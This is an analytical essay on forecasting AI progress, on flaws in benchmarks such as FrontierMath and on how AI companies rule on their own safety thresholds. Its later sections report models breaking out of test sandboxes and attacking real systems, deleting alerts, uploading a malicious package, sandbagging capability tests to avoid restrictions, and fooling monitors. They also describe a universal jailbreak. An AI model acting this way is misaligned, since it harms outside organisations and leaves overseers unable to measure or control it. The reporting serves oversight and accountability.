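By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's review, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Experts did better on four measures of AI progress, including the Olympiad, giving an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, compared with 9.7% for superforecasters. But experts were further off on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Whoever chooses the indicators can therefore influence which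 group looks more credible.

The institute also checked whether people's accuracy on the resolved questions was related to how much long-run danger they saw, and found correlations close to zero. Short-run accuracy has so far given little reason to prefer either side's view of extinction risk.

Even a dramatic indicator might leave most of the disagreement unresolved. The superforecasters who answered a follow-up survey had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225% during the tournament. In the survey, they put it at 1% if AGI arrived by 2070. The estimate from the experts who answered rose from 2% to 6%. The arrival of AGI would therefore shrink the gap between the groups from about ninefold to sixfold. Most of their disagreement seems to be about what such an AI would do, which benchmark scores can't settle.

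The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, which superforecasters considered 1% likely and experts 9%. This question will resolve on time, but the answer will depend on one person's opinion.

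## Benchmark scores and who controls the answers

A benchmark score can be disputed, even though it seems much easier to settle than a philosopher's opinion about AGI. The score is the percentage of questions a model answers correctly according to an answer key. But the company that built the model may have seen the answers, whoever runs the test can give the model more or less computing power, and the answer key can be wrong. FrontierMath, one of the hardest mathematics benchmarks, has raised all three problems.

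### Who owns FrontierMath

Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished math problems written by more than 60 mathematicians, in November 2024. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. The base set, Tiers 1–3, had 300 problems, and Epoch AI later added 50 harder ones as Tier 4. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, and software checks the result, so grading needs no human judgment.

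According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns the benchmark's 300 core problems and has the solutions to all but 50 of them. Epoch AI may test any company's models and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems or answers. An outside auditor would therefore need OpenAI's consent to check the answer key, even though OpenAI's own models are scored on the benchmark.

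The public learned of OpenAI's role only when the company announced a record score, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch AI's contract required OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement. Epoch AI asked before the November launch and got permission shortly before the December record, but still didn't say who owned the problems or had the solutions. Many of the mathematicians hadn't known of OpenAI's role either. The contract allowed Epoch AI to tell them that an AI company was paying, and Epoch AI has accepted that it should have done so more systematically.

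Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's blog post, recounts that a verbal agreement barred OpenAI from training on the problems. Outsiders can't check whether a company has kept such a promise, even a written one. A company with the answers could also test each experimental version of a model and keep the changes that raised the score, without training on the problems. Epoch AI's lead mathematician believed OpenAI's record was genuine, but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it without running its own test.

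### Two scores for o3

On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath. Most rival models scored around 2% at the time, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. *Nobody’s Perfect* quotes OpenAI's Mark Chen as saying that o3's score was reached "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model used a lot of computing power on each problem. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and it scored about 10% in Epoch AI's own test.

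| | OpenAI's test | Epoch AI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Published | December 2024 | April 2025 |
| Model | o3 before release | o3 as released |
| Problems | probably an earlier set of 180 | 290 |
| Computing | "aggressive", amount undisclosed | Epoch AI's own settings |
| Score | over 25%, with a lower figure of about 8% | about 10% |

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons for the gap: OpenAI may have used better software around the model, more computing power or a different set of problems. The different problems alone probably can't explain the gap. A score of 25% on the older set of 180 problems means 45 correct answers. If the newer set of 300 included those 180, o3 would have scored about 15% on it even if it had failed every added problem.

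BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* points out that OpenAI had also published the lower figure in December, and that it roughly matched Epoch AI's result. The smaller model o3-mini also had two scores, one of at most 10% and one of at least 25%, and Epoch AI measured 11%. In a comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, Epoch AI's lead mathematician was "pretty sure" that the public could not get the higher level of performance. The less prominent number would have been more useful to someone deciding whether to use o3.

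The two scores also caused problems for forecasters. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* used the rules of the AI Digest survey, under which a model's computing could not cost more than paying humans for the same result. A trader asked how the question would resolve if it closed immediately. The resolvers estimated what o3 and human mathematicians would each cost at 8% and at 25%, and calculated that the costs would be equal at a score of about 16%. They then concluded that they had probably misread a remark about o3's costs, and changed their answer to 24%. The trader's own guess was 5–10%, so the same announcement could have resolved the market to any of three brackets.

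### Held-out sets

Epoch AI's main safeguard is a held-out set, meaning test questions withheld from the company whose model is being tested. This protection is only partial for the core problems, because OpenAI receives the 50 held-out questions without their solutions and could pay mathematicians to solve them. The protection is stronger for Tier 4. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* explains that OpenAI has 28 of the 48 problems used for testing, while Epoch AI withholds both the questions and solutions for the other 20.

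OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs. Five were in the held-out set, which OpenAI had never received, so the model solved 25% of the held-out problems and 11% of the others. If having the answers had helped much, the model should have solved a larger share of the problems OpenAI had received. Eight solved problems are too few to rule out a small advantage, though, and the two groups may not be equally hard. Testing also makes the held-out questions less secret, since they usually have to pass through the tested company's servers.

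### An independent tester's choices

An independent tester still has to make decisions that affect the score. When Epoch AI tested xAI's Grok 4 on Tier 4 in July 2025, technical errors interrupted eight of the 48 problems. Epoch AI sent these straight to grading, where they mostly counted as wrong. Grok 4 solved one problem, for a score of 2%. It would have scored 19% if it had solved all eight interrupted problems, which is unlikely but possible. xAI had paid Epoch AI for the evaluation and provided computing credits, but Epoch AI had kept the right to publish any result.

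Testers also have to choose how to score questions that a model's safety filters block. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused a test question, they could either count the refusal as a failure or pass the question to the older Claude Opus 4.8, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. The testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded a switch to the older model on roughly 8% of its tasks, so two honest testers could publish scores several points apart for the same model.

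### When the answer key is wrong

Epoch AI originally estimated that 7% of FrontierMath's problems had errors, according to *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models*. In January 2026 it found mistakes affecting two Tier 4 problems. One mistake was in the grading software, so Epoch AI regraded old answers and credited five GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 configurations. The other was in the problem statement, and Epoch AI gave the corrected version only to models that had scored over 10%. Each Tier 4 problem is worth about two percentage points, so a model that had scored 9% missed a chance to gain about two points.

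A few months later, on May 11, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check them all. The corrected version came out on June 12. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, for a total of 147 out of 350, or 42%, six times the original estimate. Expert mathematicians had written and vetted the problems, but they were so difficult that most of the mistakes went unnoticed until AI could help look for them.

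Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that every model's scores rose while the order of the models stayed similar. Fable 5 ranked first, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. The ranking had therefore been more reliable than the percentages, which had understated every model's mathematical ability.

Digital Applied reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 went from about 35% to 72.5% on Tier 4, and attributes most of the rise to the corrections. But the corrections alone could have raised the score to 71% at most. On the old test, 35% meant 17 of 48 problems. If GPT-5.5 had failed all seven removed problems and all 12 corrected ones, and then solved those 12 after the corrections, it would have 29 of 41. *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, from The Decoder, puts the new score even higher, at about 75%. Some of the increase probably came from running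 the model again, through luck or different settings.

The errors also affect how to interpret earlier research. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the models of the time could together solve at most 70% of FrontierMath, even with unlimited attempts. Some of the remaining 30% may have seemed unsolvable only because the answer key was wrong.

Other benchmarks have similar defects. Researchers who audited Omni-MATH, a collection of 4,428 competition problems, edited 14.6% of them and marked another 5.6% as unsuitable for grading by exact answer. They then had two language models grade the same answers, and the choice of grader changed the ranking. When the two graders disagreed on sound questions, the one built for the benchmark was wrong in 96.4% of the cases that people checked. Digital Applied also mentions that some audits of tests on writing database queries found errors in more than half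 of the questions sampled.

A benchmark can avoid a faulty answer key by using problems that can be graded without one. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 68 problems, selected by the mathematician Thomas Bloom, that nobody had solved as of August 2026. Models must prove or disprove each one in Lean within a fixed budget. No company can have seen the answers in advance, but someone still has to check that each Lean statement matches the original problem.

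### Human judges and the Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI developed, uses human judges because software can't yet reliably judge work such as an architect's drawings or an animated video. Its 240 projects come from real freelance work worth a combined $144,000. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the judges compare each AI submission with the work of a paid professional. The score is the share of projects on which they consider the AI's work at least as good.

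The judges work at the Center for AI Safety, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, so the companies being ranked don't grade themselves. The best score was 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. By July 2026, Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%.

Human grading doesn't make the test conditions equal. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the spending limit per project was $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models, because Fable 5 costs more per unit of text. US export controls interrupted its test after 218 projects. If it had failed the remaining 22, its score would have been 14.6%, still the highest. The new tests also added a second AI agent that criticized the work and sent it back for changes, so part of the rise in scores since 2025 came from better software around the models.

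The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing its human judges with AI, which would have been much cheaper. The AI graders ranked the models in roughly the right order, but they gave GPT-5.5 almost three times the score the human judges did, and Opus 4.8 about 2.5 times. Opus 4.8 would have scored about 21%, more than Fable 5 got from the human judges. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted fake pictures of a 3D model, and a grader could discover this only by opening the 3D model itself.

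In November 2026, Anthropic published a score of 41.3% for its own Claude Fable 5.2. It is unclear who ran or graded the test. If the Center for AI Safety's judges graded it, the score is comparable with the 16.1% from July and represents a very large improvement in four months. If Anthropic or an AI grader did, the comparison is much weaker. A grader that overrated Fable 5.2 as much as the Center's AI graders overrated Opus 4.8 would turn a true score of 16.5% into 41.3%, so overrating could account for nearly all of the apparent improvement. Nothing suggests that Anthropic used such a grader.

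A test by someone who needs the work done is a useful check. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work and found that none met the institute's standard for an employee. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's figure, because the tasks and standard were different.

### Forecasts tied to a score that changes

FrontierMath's correction could have reversed the outcome of a bet. Traders in Manifold's market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score by Dec 31* bet on the highest score of 2026. At one point they gave a 3% chance to a result of 30–40% and a 27% chance to one of 70–80%. GPT-5.5 scored in the lower range on the old test and in the higher range on the corrected one. If it had remained the best model all year, someone who had paid 30 mana for 1,000 contracts on 30–40% would have collected 1,000 mana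 under the old version and nothing under the new one.

Under the market's rules, if Epoch AI releases an updated Tier 4 "with comparable difficulty", the new version counts, and Eli Lifland has the final say. Version 2 seems to qualify, though a trader who had bet on a low score could argue that it isn't comparable because scores nearly double on it. The rules also limit computing costs and forbid submitting several answers and keeping the best. But they use the highest "reported" accuracy and don't specify who must run the test, so a company's own figure might count.

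Manifold's *Will an AI achieve >80% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2027?*, by contrast, accepts only the original benchmark, even if Epoch AI adds new tiers or problems. Fable 5's 87% would be enough for a Yes if corrected problems still count as original. The rule doesn't cover corrected problems, so the market's creator has to decide.

Metaculus' *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks before September* covered four benchmarks in 2026. The administrators annulled the FrontierMath part and resolved the other three, probably because the June correction replaced the FrontierMath test while the question was running. Annulling that part meant they didn't have to choose a version after the fact.

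Forecasts that had already resolved kept their scores. The median forecaster in the 2025 AI Digest survey was almost exactly right about the FrontierMath score, but that score came from the uncorrected test. Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* resolved No. Forecasters cited a probable error rate of 10% as one factor, which would still have made 85% possible. If correct answers had been marked wrong on every problem later found to be flawed, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 58%. Forecasters who gave a low probability were right about the published score, but mistakes in the answer key may explain some of their success.

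Question writers can settle most of these points in advance. A question about 2027 could resolve to the highest score on version 2 of Tier 4 that Epoch AI publishes by January 31, 2028, from its own tests of models released in 2027. It could count refusals as failures and ignore any correction published after that date. Fixing the version protects traders from changes to the test, but they would be betting partly on any errors that remain in it. A writer who cares more about what AI can do could accept corrections up to the deadline and annul the question if Epoch AI replaces more than, say, a tenth of the problems.

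## Who decides whether a model has crossed a safety threshold

Unlike FrontierMath, the question of whether a model could help a beginner make a biological weapon has no answer key that people can check and correct, and letting a beginner try would be too dangerous. AI companies instead publish capability thresholds, which describe the abilities that would require stronger safeguards. Each company then decides whether its own model has crossed a threshold, even though finding that it has can delay a launch or make it more expensive.

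### How companies rule on their own models

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to speed up AI research. A model is High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating known biological or chemical threats than the tools available in 2021 did. OpenAI must have safeguards before it releases a High model. A Critical model would create a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must have safeguards even while developing it.

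OpenAI's staff first run automated tests, each with a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. The group can rule that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper study, such as tests by outside experts. Its ruling also reflects "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, so the scores alone don't determine the outcome.

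The group only makes recommendations. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision, appoints the group's members and can decide without them. The board can reverse the decision. OpenAI promises to publish its test results and reasoning for major releases, but may leave out details to protect safety or its intellectual property.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in-house experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months, and the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, the board and the trust must approve the report.

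| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Assesses the model | Safety Advisory Group | in-house experts |
| Makes the decision | chief executive or designee | chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Check from above | board can reverse it | board and trust must approve some reports |
| Outside review | when OpenAI thinks a model warrants it | if a model crosses the AI research threshold and the public report omits important information, or if the trust asks |

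Google DeepMind also decides whether its own models have crossed a threshold. The February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* calls these thresholds "critical capability levels" and has internal councils approve the company's response when a model gets close to one.

Some thresholds are hard to apply. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if, among other things, AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. If effective computing power normally grows ninefold in a year, doubled speed means two years' progress in one, or 81-fold growth. Someone at Anthropic would have to estimate the normal rate, the new rate and the reason for the difference. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) ruled that Claude Opus 4.6 was below an earlier version of this threshold, but admitted that its assessments were "more subjective than we would like". It still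 published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, which was a sensible way to rely less on a doubtful ruling.

Crossing a threshold also has fewer automatic consequences at Anthropic than it once did. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the company's original commitment to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place soon enough. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it doesn't promise to follow those recommendations if other developers don't.

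### What a rating tells a forecaster

A question such as "Will OpenAI rate a model High in cybersecurity before March 2026?" resolves according to OpenAI's decision. In November 2025, OpenAI called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max "very capable" in cybersecurity but below High. In December, Coulton (2025) reported that the company was planning as though new models could pose a High risk. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI announced in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it was treating its new coding model as High. The company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, but could not rule it out.

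That announcement would resolve the question Yes. If the question asked whether a model would "reach" High, the resolver would have a much harder decision.

OpenAI based the rating on three tests. Two showed little change from the previous coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI had rated below High. On the third, Cyber Range, the new model completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, compared with 8 for its predecessor. An attack counts as completed if the model succeeds at least once in 16 attempts, so a model that succeeds only 10% of the time has about an 81% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁶) of completing it.

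Even this test needed human judgment. In one scenario the model set off too many alarms, found a key that OpenAI's engineers had accidentally left in a log, deleted the alerts and completed the task. After the engineers fixed the mistake, the model failed, and OpenAI recorded a failure. If OpenAI had counted the unintended route, the score would have been 13 out of 15. A resolver could reasonably have counted it, because real attackers also exploit such mistakes.

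OpenAI regards passing all three tests as necessary for a High rating but not as proof of the ability. When it judges thresholds, it also counts a model's refusals to answer as successes, so that a cautious model doesn't appear less capable than it is. These are good rules for preventing harm, but they make the rating a poor measure of the danger. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that a model really has the dangerous ability. The company would rate it High 90% of the time if it does and 40% of the time if it doesn't. The chance of a High rating is then

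0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55

and the chance that a model with that rating really has the ability is 0.27/0.55, or about 49%. A company in a hurry to launch could produce the opposite error.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The High rating led to an argument about what OpenAI had to do next. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its own framework required, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI companies to publish and follow safety frameworks, and forbids misleading statements about compliance. Breaking commitments that were once voluntary could now expose OpenAI to millions of dollars in penalties.

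The dispute was about a table in the Preparedness Framework. One column lists the safeguards OpenAI must have for a model that is High in cybersecurity. These include protections "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment", in case the model acts against its developers while they use it. That entry contains no further condition, but the column beside it, which describes the risk, mentions models that could bypass OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.

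OpenAI said the safeguards were needed only if a model had both abilities, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated long-range autonomy. OpenAI called its wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it in a later version. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

The Midas Project's reading fits the text better, because OpenAI put the condition in the description of the risk and left it out of the requirement. OpenAI's reading makes sense as policy, since a model that can't act alone for long is less likely to escape its developers' control. Under the framework, a company can make that argument to meet the misalignment standard, by using tests of long-range autonomy to show that the model can't carry out the harm by itself.

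But OpenAI had no robust test of long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of tasks in a computer terminal, and on its own experts' judgment. It also acknowledged that its monitoring of internal use, which reviewed the model's actions only afterwards, would not be adequate for a formal report on those safeguards.

Some evidence in the system card suggested that the model might have long-range autonomy. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had seen it make progress on difficult security tasks after tens of hours of analysis, and OpenAI thought the Cyber Range results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". Neither finding shows that the model could complete a serious attack alone. But OpenAI used two different standards of proof. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out that capability, but treated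 it as lacking long-range autonomy because nobody had demonstrated it. If OpenAI had applied the first standard to both, it would have needed the safeguards even under its own reading of the requirement.

OpenAI wrote the rule, ran the tests and made the ruling, and it explained what the rule meant in the same document that announced the launch. The only body with clear power to challenge the ruling was the California attorney general's office, which would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Nolan's follow-up article in July mentioned no official finding.

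Even a finding against OpenAI would leave the company in charge of its thresholds. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said California's SB 53 requires little more than that a company adopt a safety plan of its choice, be honest about it and not violate it. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit that law and the European Union's code for AI developers, but the Preparedness Framework remained the basis for its decisions.

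### A break-in and the Critical threshold

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to find the answers to a security test they were taking. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model. Several outside experts told Nolan that the attack appeared to meet the Critical threshold, at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

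A model can meet the Critical threshold in cybersecurity in two ways. It can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected systems without human help. Or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. Johnston thought that, on a plain reading, the models had crossed the threshold, but acknowledged that the flaws they used might not cover "all severity levels". The second criterion doesn't include that phrase and fits the incident better, but someone would still have to decide whether Hugging Face was well protected and whether the attack was new.

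OpenAI didn't tell Nolan whether the models were Critical. In *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), sent in August, state attorneys general told the company that it may have broken state and federal law, including consumer-protection law. The letter is an accusation, not a ruling on the threshold.

Three days after the letter, on August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a different model that had not taken part in the break-in. It also repeated OpenAI's classification of Sol as High. On September 3, OpenAI released Astra and declared in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold. The resolution of a forecast that OpenAI would call a model Critical by August 31 could have depended on whether "cannot rule out" counted.

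A forecast about the promised halt would have been even harder to settle. OpenAI paused the Astra work that didn't meet its new security requirements but continued the rest. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also stopped one type of training on its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Given these steps, someone could fairly say either that OpenAI had halted development or that it hadn't. In the 27 days between the first announcement and the release, OpenAI decided that the model might be Critical, determined what safeguards this required, and judged them good enough. It was also rewriting the framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports.

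### Anthropic's ruling on its own break-ins

Anthropic had to explain similar incidents, in which its models broke into real organizations' systems during security exercises built by an outside partner. In each exercise, Claude was asked to retrieve a secret from a fictional target and told it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it connected.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, covered three incidents that the company found by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic then considered them closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and ruled that the models had been misaligned, since they had dismissed evidence that the internet was real and pursued their task recklessly.

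The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. Anthropic's researchers restarted the model from points in the transcript and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognize a real system when shown individual pieces of the same evidence without the history.

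This is far better evidence than the model's own account of what it believed, which the July explanation relied on. An internal research model had seemed to behave well because it stopped its attack when it realized that the target was real. In most of the reruns it continued, so the good outcome may have been luck. Claude Opus 4.7 had known that its target was a real company and had assumed it was allowed to attack. It became much less likely to go ahead when researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack.

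Anthropic also considered the findings less serious because it concluded that the models had stuck to their assigned tasks, had not tried to hide anything, and were unlikely to behave this way in ordinary use. The transcripts support the first two points, but the third is a prediction. When researchers recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Before doing so, the newer models always said, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so nobody knows how they would act in a real one.

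Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident, from January 2026. Staff found it while gathering transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, so outside scrutiny helped before METR began investigating. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, and Claude's review of those found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

Finding all four again is reassuring, but it doesn't show how many others a Claude reviewer might miss. In a separate test, monitors that read the models' reasoning would have overlooked the Mythos 5 incident because they treated the model's claim that it was in a simulation as true.

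Outsiders can check part of the ruling because Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript. METR can check more, because its agreement covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information. The investigation runs for eight weeks at first, and both sides must agree to extend it. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary.

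*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an incident that the UK AI Security Institute identified itself. On August 4, the institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so the faulty setup in the other four incidents can't explain this one. Anthropic planned to assess it separately.

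### When outsiders and developers get different results

Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, examined a near-final version of GPT-5.3-Codex. The model solved none of the challenges in Irregular's CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can plan and carry out a multistage attack. It passed 80% of the scenarios in OpenAI's own Cyber Range, which also tests multistage attacks.

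The tests differ in their scenarios and constraints, so both results can be right. On Irregular's other tests, GPT-5.3-Codex did better than GPT-5.2-Codex at attacking networks (86% against 68%) but slightly worse at finding and exploiting software flaws (72% against 75%). Irregular had also run the two models with different software. Its results alone would have been weaker grounds for rating GPT-5.3-Codex High and GPT-5.2-Codex below High. In this case, the developer was more cautious than the outside evaluator's results required.

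The UK AI Security Institute's tests of the safeguards were less favorable to OpenAI. Its testers took about ten hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards on many different requests. It worked on about 78% of a set of forbidden cybersecurity requests within 200 attempts each. If every request were equally difficult, the success rate would be about 0.75% per attempt, which is still useful to an attacker who can automate them. OpenAI's hired testers had found six complete universal jailbreaks in 1,375 hours, or one per 229 hours, though they worked with earlier models.

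OpenAI still decided that its safeguards were sufficient, because it expected to detect people who used jailbreaks and to fix the jailbreaks it learned about. It may have been right, but the institute's result didn't require OpenAI to delay the launch or even to justify the launch to anyone.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately gave worse answers to questions about its abilities in subjects such as biology. In some cases its reasoning mentioned avoiding restrictions on its release. A model that does this could appear to be below a threshold it has crossed, a problem that affects all rulings on thresholds. OpenAI's framework accounts for this by letting the company assume a higher score than it measured. Apollo also warned that GPT-5.3-Codex's growing skill at sabotage weakens safety arguments based on what a model can't do.

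### Access, money and independence

Outside evaluators depend on developers for access to unreleased models, and usually for permission to discuss confidential details. Their funding differs. The UK institute and CAISI are government bodies. METR has said in the past that it doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has used free computing credits from them. Commercial testers need customers, and the obvious customers are the companies whose models they test.

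OpenAI's framework provides for outside testing when the company thinks a model warrants it and suitable testers are available. The company's Safety Advisory Group may also seek independent opinions. Outsiders can supply evidence this way, but they don't vote on whether a model has crossed a threshold.

Anthropic's policy has more detailed rules for the people who review its Risk Reports. Reviewing organizations, individual reviewers and the reviewers' superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also may not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works there. Anthropic selects the reviewers, but since April 2026 the trust has had to approve them. The reviewers see the report with almost nothing removed and have 30 days to comment. They may publish criticism of the report and of how Anthropic treated them, as long as they don't reveal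 confidential information.

These rules are good but have some large gaps. The policy warns against reviewers whose revenue and success depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies, so a firm that got 90% of its revenue from AI labs might still qualify. Anthropic must hold a full review only if a model crosses its automated research threshold and the public version of the report omits too much for readers to judge the risk. Anthropic itself decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, though the trust can close this gap by requesting a review at any time. A separate outside review, about once a year, checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures but not whether its conclusions were right.

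### Who could overrule a company

A new Illinois law is the first to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). An auditor's report can expose a bad ruling, but doesn't by itself stop a launch. If developers choose and pay their auditors, as companies generally do for financial audits, the auditors will have the same conflict of interest as other paid testers.

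Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire their own outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), a Reuters report. The accord is voluntary, so an auditor who thought a model was Critical could tell the company but couldn't change the model's rating. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until January 31, 2027, so the companies may hire auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check.

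Congress is considering giving the government the final decision. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals, none of which had become law by December 4. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies, where they could see evidence that outsiders now see only by agreement. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

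Much would depend on who bore the burden of proof. Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. OpenAI had restricted work on Astra because it could not rule out a Critical ability, but under Anthropic's draft, that doubt alone would not have allowed the government to stop the launch.
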